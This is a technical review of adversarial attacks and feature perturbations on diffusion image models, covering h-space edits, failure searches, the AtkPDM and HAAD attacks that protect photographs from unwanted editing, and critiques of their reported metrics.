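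High-dimensional geometry explains much of why the bottleneck responds weakly to random noise. The face model has 32,768 bottleneck values, so a random vector typically has only about 1/181 of its length along any one chosen direction. A random vector as long as the smile offset therefore moves the features about 0.6% as far in the smile direction, and one three times as long moves them less than 2% as far. If the other directions affected the output as strongly as the smile direction does, the random vector would still change the picture a great deal, so the weak response suggests that strong directions are rare.

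The smile offset is nearly the same at every step, so its effects accumulate, whereas the effects of a different random vector at each step would partly cancel. This may add to the difference.

Random values have different effects when added to the bottleneck and to the predicted noise, mostly because of the layers after the bottleneck. Values added to the predicted noise appear directly in the image estimate as speckle, while those added to the bottleneck pass through the upsampling half of the network, which tends to turn them into changes in the face. Kwon and colleagues also trained their offset network at layers other than the bottleneck, which is the eighth of the diffusion network's numbered layers. Offsets in the first six layers hardly changed the picture, and those after the ninth left severe artifacts.

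*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports a similar contrast between principal-component directions and random directions of equal length. The random directions barely change the image at small scales and degrade it at large ones. This qualifies Kwon and colleagues' result, which compared random noise with a smile direction only up to three times that direction's length. Both papers rely mainly on example pictures, which show a contrast but don't give a ratio between the effects.

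Habibian, Ghodrati and colleagues (2023), in *Clockwork Diffusion*, disturbed features much more heavily in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They replaced each activation $f$ with

$$\mu_f+\sqrt{a}\,(f-\mu_f)+\sqrt{1-a}\;z,$$

where $\mu_f$ is the mean of the feature map and $z$ is random noise with the same standard deviation as the map. With $a=0.3$, noise makes up 70% of the variance. The typical change to an activation is then about 0.95 of that standard deviation, so the disturbance is nearly as large as the features' own variation.

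The experiment applied noise to the output of one upsampling layer at a time, starting after different numbers of normal steps in a 20-step run. Noise in the lowest-resolution layer caused no noticeable change in the final picture if it started after just a few normal steps. If it started earlier, it mostly changed what the picture showed. Noise in the higher-resolution layers caused fine-grained artifacts, even when it started somewhat later in the run. The bottleneck and the downsampling layers showed the same general pattern.

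The denoiser tolerates random errors in low-resolution features once the layout has settled, but it still needs the information they carry. When Habibian and colleagues replaced these features entirely with noise ($a=0$), the output changed much more and its quality fell. They also replaced the low-resolution layers of an eight-step model with a small network. The FID was 24.45 when this network was used at every other step with access to the previous step's features, and 117.64 when it was used at every step without them.

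SDEdit skips the noisiest steps and starts from a noised photograph, which already contains much of the layout. Random feature noise should therefore damage its edits less than it damages pictures generated from scratch, although Habibian and colleagues didn't test this.

Averaging helps explain why such large random disturbances can have so little effect. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a convolution with weights $\lambda_{ij}$ multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_{ij}^2}$. A 3×3 filter with equal weights of 1/9 cuts independent noise to a third but passes a uniform shift in full. Similarly, an attention token that averages 256 others equally reduces their independent noise to a sixteenth but preserves a change common to all of them. A chosen pattern can make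 its contributions add up, as in the encoder of a latent model.

Their evidence from a real network is weaker. They report average filter norms of 0.20 and 0.15 for two downsampling layers of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and take this to confirm that the layers suppress noise. But the formula covers one filter on one input channel, and a real layer sums over hundreds of channels. If 320 channels carried independent noise of equal strength, filters with a norm of 0.20 would multiply the noise's standard deviation by about 3.6. A useful test would compare how much the noise grows with how much the signal grows.

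Lim and colleagues also found that abrupt changes in the bottleneck features early in a run are associated with artifacts in the final image. Their method compares the features at each step with a running average and shrinks the values that deviate most, which improved image quality across several models. This is also an activation intervention, and it suggests that some deviations do harm when they occur in the wrong place. They prove that a correction can move the score by at most an amount proportional to the size of the feature change. This bound must hold for the most sensitive direction, so it may be far larger than the effect of a random change.

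### Reaching the features from the image

All these experiments change features directly, whereas Park and colleagues change the input, which changes the features indirectly. They pause the reverse process at one step, find the input directions $v_i$ that change the bottleneck features most, shift the input along one of them, and let the process finish. The input is the noised image in a pixel-space model and the noised latent code in Stable Diffusion.

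The results are recognisable edits, even though no text or labels guided the search. Simply adding $v$ to the noised image sometimes left noise in the result. They therefore used the difference that $v$ makes to the denoiser's prediction:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\gamma\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t+v,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. They also found that the leading patterns are smooth early in the reverse process and become finer later. This may matter for an attacker, because denoising removes fine speckle more readily than smooth changes. The patterns that move the bottleneck most at low noise levels may be ones that the model later removes.

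These edits don't show that a faint change to a photograph would have the same effect. At step 600, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.16, so a pixel change to the photograph must be about six times as large as the shift it produces in the noised image. Park and colleagues also didn't restrict their shifts to an adversarial budget.

Whether a controllable edit counts as a vulnerability depends on who makes the change and what they can change. When someone running a model adds a smile in h-space, they get the edit they wanted and there is no attack. The same shift would be a vulnerability if the owner of a photograph could cause it with an almost invisible pixel change and so defeat a stranger's edit. The protection would work even if the edited tennis photograph looked realistic, as long as the two men in it were unrecognisable.

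A classification experiment gives some evidence that faint pixel changes can affect the features. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) froze a pixel-space diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe on its features. The probe is a single layer that predicts the class from a weighted sum of feature values. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, they took the features from the bottleneck and averaged them over positions. They then attacked the input pixels, keeping the added noise the same throughout to avoid gradient masking.

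The probe was more robust than an ordinary classifier at small budgets, but much less robust than a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Faint pixel changes can therefore move bottleneck features across a class boundary. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the middle of the U-Net hardly changed during a denoising-loss attack, because a feature change $\Delta h$ changes the output of a probe with weights $w$ by $w^\top\Delta h$. Even a small change can alter the probe's prediction if it points along $w$.

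Earlier robustness figures for such features were too high. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes reported 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier built on fixed diffusion features with random noise. Huang and colleagues note that a simple attack that averages over noise draws lowers this to 17.3%. When they instead fine-tuned the diffusion network on adversarial examples, robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 55.76%, about the same as the 55.27% of a standard adversarially trained classifier. The original features were evidently a good starting point but not robust enough on their own.

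Perturbations that fooled the probe also contained less high-frequency detail than those that fooled an ordinary classifier, which suggests that the features respond less to speckle. None of these tests shows how the perturbations would affect a generated picture. The upsampling half of the denoiser may depend on quite different feature directions from those the probe uses, and the model could still edit an image well when the probe mislabels it.

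### Searching for bad starting noise

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a method that looks for failures at the start of generation. SAGE changes the starting noise, the text prompt or the numerical representation of a word, but never changes internal features directly. Liu and colleagues tested it on several text-to-image diffusion models, including the pixel-space DeepFloyd IF, where the starting noise has the shape of an image instead of a latent code.

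For the noise search, SAGE fixes a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and looks for a shift $d_z$ that stops the cat from appearing. A set of image classifiers checks the result. One of them uses only outlines, which makes it harder for the search to succeed by fooling the classifiers instead of the generator. Human reviewers found that more than 80% of the failures were genuine errors by the generator.

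Gradients tend to vanish over hundreds of denoising steps, so SAGE adds a shortcut during the search. At an intermediate step, it replaces the current noisy image or code $z_t$ with $0.9\,z_t+0.1\,d_z$, which gives the gradient a shorter path back to the shift $d_z$. It removes the shortcut before producing the final picture, so the failure must come from the starting noise alone.

The search found connected regions of starting noise that lead to distorted pictures whatever the prompt. It also found noise that gives a natural picture without the requested object, often with a background that suits the object. In the examples that Liu and colleagues show, every picture made from the optimised noise failed.

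These failures show that the process of turning noise into an image has weak spots, including in models without an encoder. They provide little evidence about photographs, however, because SAGE can shift each noise value by up to 1, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. On the standard schedule, perturbing a photograph by 16/255 changes the noised image at step 500 by at most about 0.035 per value. The photograph's owner also can't choose the noise, because the person running the editor draws it.

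Liu and colleagues aim for noise that isn't an outlier, but a shift that used the whole range and was unrelated to the original noise would make the combined noise about 40% longer than a normal draw. Noise that long would practically never arise by chance in the 12,288 dimensions of a 64×64 colour image. The failures therefore count as ordinary unreliability only if the shifts that caused them were much smaller or largely preserved the noise's length.

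In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) diagnose instability instead of searching for failures. They study Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two latent models with transformer denoisers, using the Jacobian of the map from the latent code to the finished image. They change the latent code in small steps or blend one starting noise into another, but don't change the internal features directly.

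Local scaling at each point is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, so it is high where small code changes cause large image changes. Local complexity measures how fast the strongest direction turns as the code moves. If that direction turns quickly, continuing to move the code the same way soon stops producing the same kind of change in the image.

Liang and colleagues compared normal prompts with odd ones, such as a melting chair or a chicken with teeth. For normal prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, local complexity correlated at 0.41 with the amount of fine detail in the image change along the strongest direction. For odd prompts this correlation fell to 0.08, while the one for local scaling hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.82. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model bends its image space to reconcile conflicting demands, without producing more visible detail.

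The blending test, which moved smoothly from one starting noise to another and tracked the final latent code, gives more direct evidence of instability. With odd prompts, the code's path was 18% longer on average. The largest jump was also 11% bigger on average, but it was bigger in only 57% of the paired runs, so sudden breaks were not a consistent effect.

They also propose detecting failed images automatically by dividing local complexity by the detail measure. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen odd image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They say local scaling fails at this task because its AUROC was 0.199, but reversing that measure would give 0.801, nearly as good as the ratio. An AUROC of 0.199 also means that odd images usually had lower local scaling, which conflicts with their description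 of a surge.

The main limitation for questions of adversarial robustness is that the Jacobian is estimated from only a small set of random directions, because the full matrix is too large. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has only a very small component along any particular direction, so the strongest response in the sample may be much weaker than one an attacker could find with gradients.

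## Attacking the bottleneck features of pixel-space models

Shih and colleagues found that attacking the denoiser's bottleneck can spoil edits made by pixel-space models that withstand attacks on the denoising loss. They published the method, AtkPDM, at the AI conference AAAI in April 2025. AtkPDM limits how different the photograph looks rather than how much any pixel may change, so its success doesn't overturn the earlier negative results. Its changes are probably larger than Xue and Chen's tests allowed.

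### One round of the attack

AtkPDM starts with two copies of a photograph, keeps one clean, and perturbs the other over 300 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a noising step at random (between 0 and 500 in the experiments) and add that much noise to both copies.
2. Pass both noised copies through the U-Net and record the activations of its middle block.
3. Compute the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of activations, and move every value of the perturbed copy by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the distance.
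4. Measure how different the perturbed copy now looks from the original. While the difference exceeds a limit $\delta$, take gradient steps that reduce it.

The attack never runs the full denoising process, so it avoids the memory problem that limited Salman and colleagues' diffusion attack. On one graphics card, it took about 300 seconds per image and used 24 GB of memory.

To compute the distance in step 3, Shih and colleagues treat each set of activations as draws from a Gaussian distribution. If the clean copy's features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the perturbed copy's have $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$, the squared distance has a closed form:

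$$\mathcal{W}_2^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\left(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

For a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2$. If the clean feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attack can reach a distance of 3 either by shifting the mean to 3 or by raising the standard deviation to 4.

Means and covariances don't depend on where each activation is. If they are computed over the 64 positions of an 8×8 bottleneck, swapping the features on the left with those on the right leaves the distance at zero. To increase the distance, the attack would have to change which features are present or how strong they are, not just their positions.

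The paper's text adds the same noise to both copies, but its pseudocode draws separate noise for each. In the first round the two copies are identical, so with shared noise their features are identical too. The distance is then at its minimum of zero, and the gradient gives no usable direction. With separate noise the attack can start, but part of the distance comes from the noise rather than the perturbation.

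### A limit on appearance

Step 4 replaces the usual pixel budget. Both copies go through VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the attack adds up the Wasserstein distances between their features at several layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathcal{W}_2\left(\phi_\ell(x),\ \phi_\ell(x^{\text{adv}})\right)\le\delta .$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the output of the classifier's layer $\ell$. Shih and colleagues score the perturbed photographs with LPIPS, which also compares classifier features. The attack therefore optimises something close to the metric used to score it, so LPIPS may make the attack look better than it is.

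Unlike PGD, the procedure doesn't limit how much a single pixel can change, and its steps are large, at 100/255 for churches and cats and 50/255 for faces. When the attack works on pixels directly, one step of 100/255 moves every colour value by 50 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from −1 to 1, or by 100 if they run from 0 to 1. The gradient steps on the fidelity loss then pull the image back until it is similar enough to the original, as measured using the classifier. Shih and colleagues report the step sizes but not the value of $\delta$.

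At the end, they keep the perturbation only on the photograph's main object to make it less noticeable. This makes errors averaged over the whole image look smaller. If the object fills a quarter of the image, the root-mean-square error on the object is twice that of the whole image.

### Searching through an autoencoder

A second version, AtkPDM+, optimises a compressed code of the photograph instead of its pixels. It uses the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$ of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are unrelated to the pixel-space model under attack. The attacker encodes the photograph once, then changes the code $z$ in both the attack and repair steps of every round, decoding it to obtain the current image. Editing the resulting picture does not require an autoencoder.

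The gradient of the loss with respect to the code is $J_{\mathcal{D}}^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, where $J_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the derivative of the decoder's output with respect to the code. A small change $\Delta z$ to the code changes the picture by about $J_{\mathcal{D}}\,\Delta z$. The code has only about 2% as many values as the picture, so around any given code the attack can reach at most about 2% of the possible pixel directions. The decoder learned to use these directions for real photographs, and they mostly exclude independent speckle.

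Encoding and decoding a photograph with the autoencoder changes it even without an attack. When Lee and colleagues reconstructed clean photographs with the standard encoder, the reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.14. AtkPDM+ images of churches have an LPIPS of 0.13, so much of their visible difference from the originals may be ordinary reconstruction error.

### Results on three models

Shih and colleagues tested three U-Nets that generate 256×256 pictures of churches, cats and celebrity faces. These models take no text prompt, so they used SDEdit, which redraws each photograph from step 500. They edited 30 photographs with each model, half from its training set and half from the web.

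The AtkPDM paper compares its attack with two that target the denoising loss. One raises the loss, as AdvDM does, and the other lowers it, which Xue and colleagues found works well on latent models. In a good attack, LPIPS is low between the original and attacked photographs but high between the edits made from them with the same seed.

| Model | Attack | Photograph: SSIM | Photograph: LPIPS | Edit: SSIM | Edit: LPIPS | Edit: CLIP similarity |
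|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | Raise loss | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| | Lower loss | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | AtkPDM | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| | AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Cats | Raise loss | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| | Lower loss | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| | AtkPDM | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| | AtkPDM+ | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
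| Faces | Raise loss | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| | Lower loss | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| | AtkPDM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| | AtkPDM+ | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The denoising-loss attacks damage the photographs badly but barely change the edits. On faces, raising the loss gives the photograph an LPIPS of 0.64, yet the edit differs from the clean edit by only 0.02. AtkPDM changes the photograph less and the edit more. On churches, thirty images are enough to establish the difference. The edits' average LPIPS differs by 0.16 between AtkPDM+ and raising the loss. The standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.09, respectively, so each average has a standard error of less than 0.02.

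AtkPDM+ is much weaker on cats, where it only matches the loss-lowering attack's 0.18 and leaves a CLIP-based similarity of 0.92. It also alters the cat photographs least, with an LPIPS of 0.09. The repair step was 5/255 for cats, compared with 40/255 for churches and 35/255 for faces. Because both the tuning and the model differed, these figures can't show whether the cat model is more robust or the attack on it was gentler.

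The other weak case is DeepFloyd IF, the text-to-image system that Xue and Chen had also attacked. Its edits had an LPIPS of only 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a baseline that damages the photograph more. DeepFloyd IF was trained on a far wider range of pictures than the other three models, and it is the closest of the four to what a stranger would use on someone's photograph. The strong results all come from small models, each trained on one kind of picture.

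None of the scores distinguishes a ruined edit from a different but believable one. If the church model turned an attacked photograph into another believable church, LPIPS would rise and CLIP-based similarity might fall. The example pictures do show corrupted buildings and faces, but a measure of realism such as FID, which Xue and Chen reported, would have helped to show how often such corruption occurs.

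### What the feature loss contributes

AtkPDM differs from earlier attacks in its loss and its limit on appearance, and AtkPDM+ also differs in its autoencoder. An ablation on the church model changes one or two of these at a time. The PSNR column refers to the photographs.

| Loss | Limit on appearance | Autoencoder | Photograph: LPIPS | Photograph: PSNR (dB) | Edit: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
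| Denoising | no | no | 0.73 | 28.17 | 0.17 |
| Denoising | no | yes | 0.17 | 29.78 | 0.15 |
| Denoising | yes | yes | 0.13 | 30.30 | 0.08 |
| Feature | yes | no | 0.26 | 28.22 | 0.40 |
| Feature | yes | yes | 0.13 | 28.64 | 0.33 |

The best evidence in the paper that the choice of loss matters comes from comparing the third and fifth rows. Both use the autoencoder and the limit on appearance, and in both the photographs have an LPIPS of 0.13 and nearly the same SSIM (0.82 and 0.81). Replacing the denoising loss with the feature loss raises the effect on the edit from 0.08 to 0.33.

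The third row also serves as a partial control for the autoencoder. Those photographs went through the same encoder and decoder and were attacked as well, but their edits differed from the clean edits by only 0.08. Reconstruction error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 0.33. Editing photographs that had only been encoded and decoded would have settled the question.

Shih and colleagues' description of the ablation doesn't match their table. They write that adding the fidelity loss to the older attack drastically lowers image quality while the attack performs better than theirs. In the table, adding the loss improves the photographs' LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.13 and weakens the effect on the edits from 0.15 to 0.08. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of the two losses.

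A greater problem is that the rows match in LPIPS but not in PSNR. The photographs attacked through their features have a PSNR 1.66 dB lower, so their pixel error is larger, though how much larger depends on whether the PSNR values are correct.

### How large are the changes?

PSNR converts directly to a root-mean-square pixel error on the 0–255 scale:

$$\text{error}=255\times10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}.$$

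For the AtkPDM+ church images, a PSNR of 28.64 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 9.4 levels out of 255. The largest change to any value must be at least that big, so these images would exceed a budget of 8/255. They might still fit within 16/255, the largest budget that Xue and Chen tried.

But the PSNR values in the paper look wrong, because they hardly change while every other measure changes a great deal. Church photographs with an LPIPS of 0.73 and of 0.26 have almost the same PSNR, 28.17 and 28.22 dB. In the paper's test on a latent model, *Mist* left the edits of churches with an LPIPS of 0.76, an SSIM of 0.14 and a CLIP-based similarity of 0.48 to the clean edits. Yet their PSNR is 27.95 dB, or about 10 levels of error out of 255, and two pictures that close would normally look almost the same.

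A common programming error would produce this pattern. Programs usually store images as 8-bit whole numbers, which wrap around after 255. A difference of 20 levels should add 400 to the squared error, but 8-bit arithmetic stores 400 − 256 = 144, and a difference of 16 adds nothing. If the differences are large and spread evenly over all possible values, the stored squares average 105.5, which gives a PSNR of 27.9 dB. The reported PSNR therefore tends to settle near 28 dB, however much two images differ. The lowest average in the paper's results on these models is 27.95 dB.

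The same mistake appears in *How does the leaderboard PSNR calculated?* (2018), a forum thread from an image-compression challenge. A participant had computed a PSNR of 31.81 dB, while the leaderboard showed 26.72 dB, and traced the gap to 8-bit arrays.

If errors follow a bell curve with a root-mean-square size of 20 levels, the true PSNR is 22.1 dB. With 8-bit wraparound, the calculation returns 28.7 dB, close to the 28.64 dB reported for AtkPDM+. This is only a rough guide because real errors have more extreme values than a bell curve.

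Figures from other papers also make a true error of 16 to 20 levels seem more likely than 9.4. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a PSNR between 22.4 and 23.2 dB for classifier attacks with an LPIPS between 0.108 and 0.143. The clean reconstructions by Lee and colleagues had a PSNR of 23.68 dB. AtkPDM+ images pass through the same kind of autoencoder, so it would be surprising if their PSNR were 5 dB higher with an attack added. None of these comparisons is exact, because the studies used different photographs.

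Recomputing PSNR from the saved images would show which estimate is right. If the larger one is, AtkPDM+ changes many pixels by more than 16/255, and probably some by far more. Its success would then be compatible with Xue and Chen's finding that pixel-space models withstand perturbations of up to 16/255.

The error also affects the ablation. Under the same bell-shaped assumption, the 30.30 dB in the denoising-loss row corresponds to a pixel change of about 10 levels, and the 28.64 dB in the feature-loss row to about 20. The two attacks would have equal LPIPS, but the feature attack would have changed the pixels twice as much. The ablation shows that the feature loss is more effective when perceptual change is limited, but not that it would be more effective when pixel change is limited.

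An attack constrained to look natural can still change individual pixels by large amounts. Chen (2024) fools classifiers by optimising the latent code of a diffusion model, and shows a natural-looking example whose largest pixel change is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel attacks shown for comparison stay within 0.063, or 16/255. Moving an edge slightly, or changing the texture of a patch of grass, can turn a dark pixel bright without attracting attention.

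For the owner of the tennis photograph, who wants a picture that still looks good, a limit on appearance may be more sensible than a limit on the largest change to a single pixel. It is unclear whether AtkPDM+ meets that standard, since Shih and colleagues report no test with viewers and list visual quality among the method's limitations. Viewers easily spotted Shaar and colleagues' attacked images, which also came from a Stable Diffusion decoder and had a similar pixel error.

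### Fragile features or a changed picture?

The denoising-loss attacks changed the photographs more visibly but affected the edits less, so the kind of change matters, not only its size. The bottleneck may be fragile, so that odd pixel patterns push its features far outside their normal range and the rest of the network can't process them correctly. Or the bottleneck may encode what the picture shows, so that moving its features a long way means altering the picture itself, for instance by shifting broad areas of light and colour. In that case, the model would be correctly editing a somewhat different photograph.

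Two results suggest that the attacks work by changing the picture itself. AtkPDM+ is limited to changes that an image decoder can produce, which are roughly the on-manifold changes that denoising preserves, yet it still does much of the damage that AtkPDM does. The perturbations also keep their effect after JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail.

The noising steps that work best also fit this reading. When Shih and colleagues fixed the step instead of drawing it at random, the attack was most effective between steps 400 and 500. Noise dominates the image at those steps, so a pattern has to be strong or coarse to influence the denoiser. Park and colleagues also found that the patterns that moved the bottleneck most at high noise levels were smooth. But Shih and colleagues show the effect of the step only with example pictures. All the edits also began at step 500, so the effect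 may partly reflect a match between the attack and the edit, and a photograph's owner wouldn't know an edit's starting step in advance.

In a slide deck about the work, Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models are robust to "pixel-level" perturbations but susceptible to "perceptual-level" ones. Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and they agree with Xue and Chen about small pixel changes.

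The amplification is harder to explain in this way. AtkPDM+ changes church photographs by an LPIPS of 0.13 and their edits by 0.33. If the model were just editing a slightly different church, one might expect the edits to differ about as much as the photographs do. The denoising-loss attack also changes the photographs by 0.13, but it changes the edits by only 0.08. However, an edit from step 500 redraws much of the picture, and a small shift in the layout might lead the model to generate quite different details. A useful control would be a harmless change of the same LPIPS, such as slightly warmer light or a small rotation. If the resulting edits also differed by 0.33, the amplification would not be adversarial.

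Shih and colleagues offer some evidence that the attack acts on the features. In one example, the distance between the bottleneck features rises during the attack, while the fidelity loss climbs to its limit and stays there. In another, they follow a clean and an attacked image through an edit and show the activations of a block near the output. The activations look alike at step 500 and diverge as denoising proceeds. But activations depend on the current image, so they would diverge whenever two edits produced increasingly different images, whatever the cause. They don't report feature distances across all the test images, so readers can't check whether the photographs whose features changed most also had the worst edits.

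An activation intervention could directly test whether the damage passes through the bottleneck. At every step of editing the attacked photograph, it would replace the bottleneck features with those recorded while editing the clean one. If the edit recovered, the damage must pass through the bottleneck. If the edit stayed spoiled, the damage must come through the skip connections, and the bottleneck would be a useful target for the search but not the weak part of the network.

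A simpler experiment, and the most informative one missing, would be to run the feature loss with ordinary PGD at 8/255 and 16/255 on the same three models. This would show whether the bottleneck is vulnerable at the perturbation sizes where the denoising-loss attack failed. Huang, Chen and Lin showed that faint pixel changes can move bottleneck features enough to change a classifier's decision, but it is still unknown whether they can move them enough to spoil a picture.

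### Transfer and later work

An image's owner rarely knows which model someone else will use to edit it, so Shih and colleagues also computed perturbations on the church model and ran the same images through a model trained on bedrooms. The perturbations kept most of their effect, though the edits' LPIPS fell from 0.33 to 0.29, while CLIP-based similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and SSIM from 0.79 to 0.86.

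This result is expected if the attack changes the picture, since any model would then receive a different photograph. It is also compatible with fragile features, because models of similar design can share weaknesses, and adversarial perturbations often transfer between classifiers. Both models are unconditional U-Nets for 256×256 images, so the test varies little besides the training pictures. It also lacks a control. Churches are unlike anything in the bedroom model's training set, so its edits of them may be unusually sensitive to any small change. The LPIPS for the denoising-loss attack on the bedroom model would have shown how much of the 0.29 is due to AtkPDM.

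Nobody appears to have published a replication of AtkPDM or a direct reply to it by the end of 2026. Five months after AtkPDM was published, Yang and colleagues still called the pixel-space U-Net "extremely robust". Their evidence comes from attacks on the denoising loss under a pixel budget, whereas AtkPDM uses a different loss and a different limit on the perturbation. Other researchers have adopted the idea of attacking features, mostly for latent models. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025), for example, collects features from all the blocks of a U-Net, on the grounds that the predicted noise alone is a poor proxy for what the network computes.

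## Attacks on features and attention in latent models

The encoder of a latent diffusion model is already a weak point, so it's unclear whether attacking the model's internal features adds anything. The gradient of any feature loss also passes through the encoder. When a feature attack does more damage than an attack on the denoising loss, the reason may be that it pushes the denoiser's features in a more harmful direction, or only that it moves the latent code farther.

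Most of the studies below protect photographs of people, and they use the same two measures. The first is the fraction of output pictures in which a face detector finds no face, which good protection raises. The second is face similarity, which compares face-recognition embeddings of the output and the real person, and good protection lowers it.

### Retraining the bottleneck during the attack

HAAD takes its name from h-space, but its loss doesn't measure any movement there. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection against Few-Shot Personalization*, use the ordinary denoising loss $L$ and make two updates in every round:

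$$W_h\leftarrow W_h-l\,\nabla_{W_h}L,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_b\!\left(\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL\right).$$

Here $W_h$ is the set of weights in the U-Net's middle block, which produces the bottleneck features, and $l$ is a learning rate. The first update trains this block to denoise the perturbed photograph better, and the second changes the photograph to make denoising harder again. This prepares the perturbation for an imitator who later retrains the model on the photograph. A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the matrices that produce keys and values in the middle block's cross-attention. Keys determine which words of the prompt each part of the image draws on, and values determine what it receives from them.

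HAAD is therefore a denoising-loss attack on a partly retrained model, whereas AtkPDM directly maximises the distance between bottleneck features.

Xu and colleagues perturbed 200 photographs of ten people with a budget of 4/255. An imitator then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these photographs using DreamBooth with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. In the table, ACE is the targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues, and CAAT is an earlier attack that trains cross-attention weights throughout the U-Net.

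| Attack | Weights trained during the attack (millions) | No face found | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.005 | 0.690 |
| AdvDM | 859.5 | 0.005 | 0.763 |
| ACE | 123.1 | 0.015 | 0.608 |
| CAAT | 19.2 | 0.080 | 0.555 |
| HAAD | 97.0 | 0.085 | 0.518 |
| HAAD-KV | 5.2 | 0.100 | 0.508 |

HAAD clearly beats AdvDM, which left the faces more recognisable than no protection did. But the two runs differ in more than which weights they train. According to the parameter counts, this version of AdvDM trained the whole denoiser, although the original attack keeps it fixed. It also ran for 1,000 steps at ten times HAAD's learning rate. A better-controlled baseline would have been HAAD with its learning rate set to zero, which is a plain loss attack with everything else unchanged.

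CAAT is a closer comparison for HAAD-KV because it uses the same number of steps, step size and learning rate. HAAD-KV lowered face similarity by 0.046 more than CAAT did, but the difference shrank to 0.016 when the imitator used Custom Diffusion, which trains only attention layers. For SDEdit edits of faces, HAAD-KV lowered CLIP-based similarity from 79.3 to 75.6 on a 100-point scale, and ACE lowered it to 75.5. The bottleneck seems to be a slightly better place to retrain than the cross-attention layers as a whole, but these results don't show that it is especially fragile.

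Xu and colleagues also tried to show that HAAD-KV disturbs h-space. They computed the principal components of the bottleneck activations for clean and protected images and compared them by cosine similarity. At 4/255 the similarity was 0.30 for the top five components and 0.02 for the top fifty. They interpret this as a large shift in meaning but give no baseline. Lower-ranked components often explain nearly equal amounts of variance, so their directions can change a great deal between two samples of clean images. Comparing two such samples, or adding random noise of the same size, would show how much of the change the attack caused. Their theoretical argument doesn't make up for the missing baseline, because in it they add the gradient to $W_h$, whereas the algorithm subtracts it.

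In HAAD's viewer test, 26 people saw original and perturbed photographs side by side and said which was perturbed, or that the two were the same. They picked the perturbed one 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, 61% at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. Most of the attacks below use budgets nearer the upper end of this range, where a careful viewer would probably notice the change.

### Features and attention throughout a U-Net

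*Anti-Inpainting* does use a feature distance as its loss. It protects photographs against inpainting, in which someone marks part of a picture and has the model redraw it. The attack joins the outputs of all the U-Net's blocks, from $f_0$ to $f_{10}$, into one long vector $F$. It first averages this vector over many random starting codes for the clean photograph, which gives $\bar F$, and then maximises

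$$\left\|F(x_0+\delta)-\bar F\right\|_2^2$$

with a budget of 16/255 and 800 steps. It also enlarges or shrinks the mask at random, so that the perturbation works for masks the owner didn't foresee. If a starting code already produces features far from $\bar F$, the attack draws another, to avoid spending its budget on cases it has already won.

The tests used 42 images with several masks and prompts. The LPIPS between the protected and unprotected results was 0.595, compared with 0.402 for AdvDM, and face similarity was 0.491, compared with 0.677. AdvDM doesn't vary the masks, but DiffusionGuard, an earlier defence that does, reached an LPIPS of 0.576. In a simulation of a forger who makes five attempts and keeps the best, DiffusionGuard did better, with an LPIPS of 0.434 against 0.408. Much of the advantage over AdvDM may therefore come from preparing for unknown masks.

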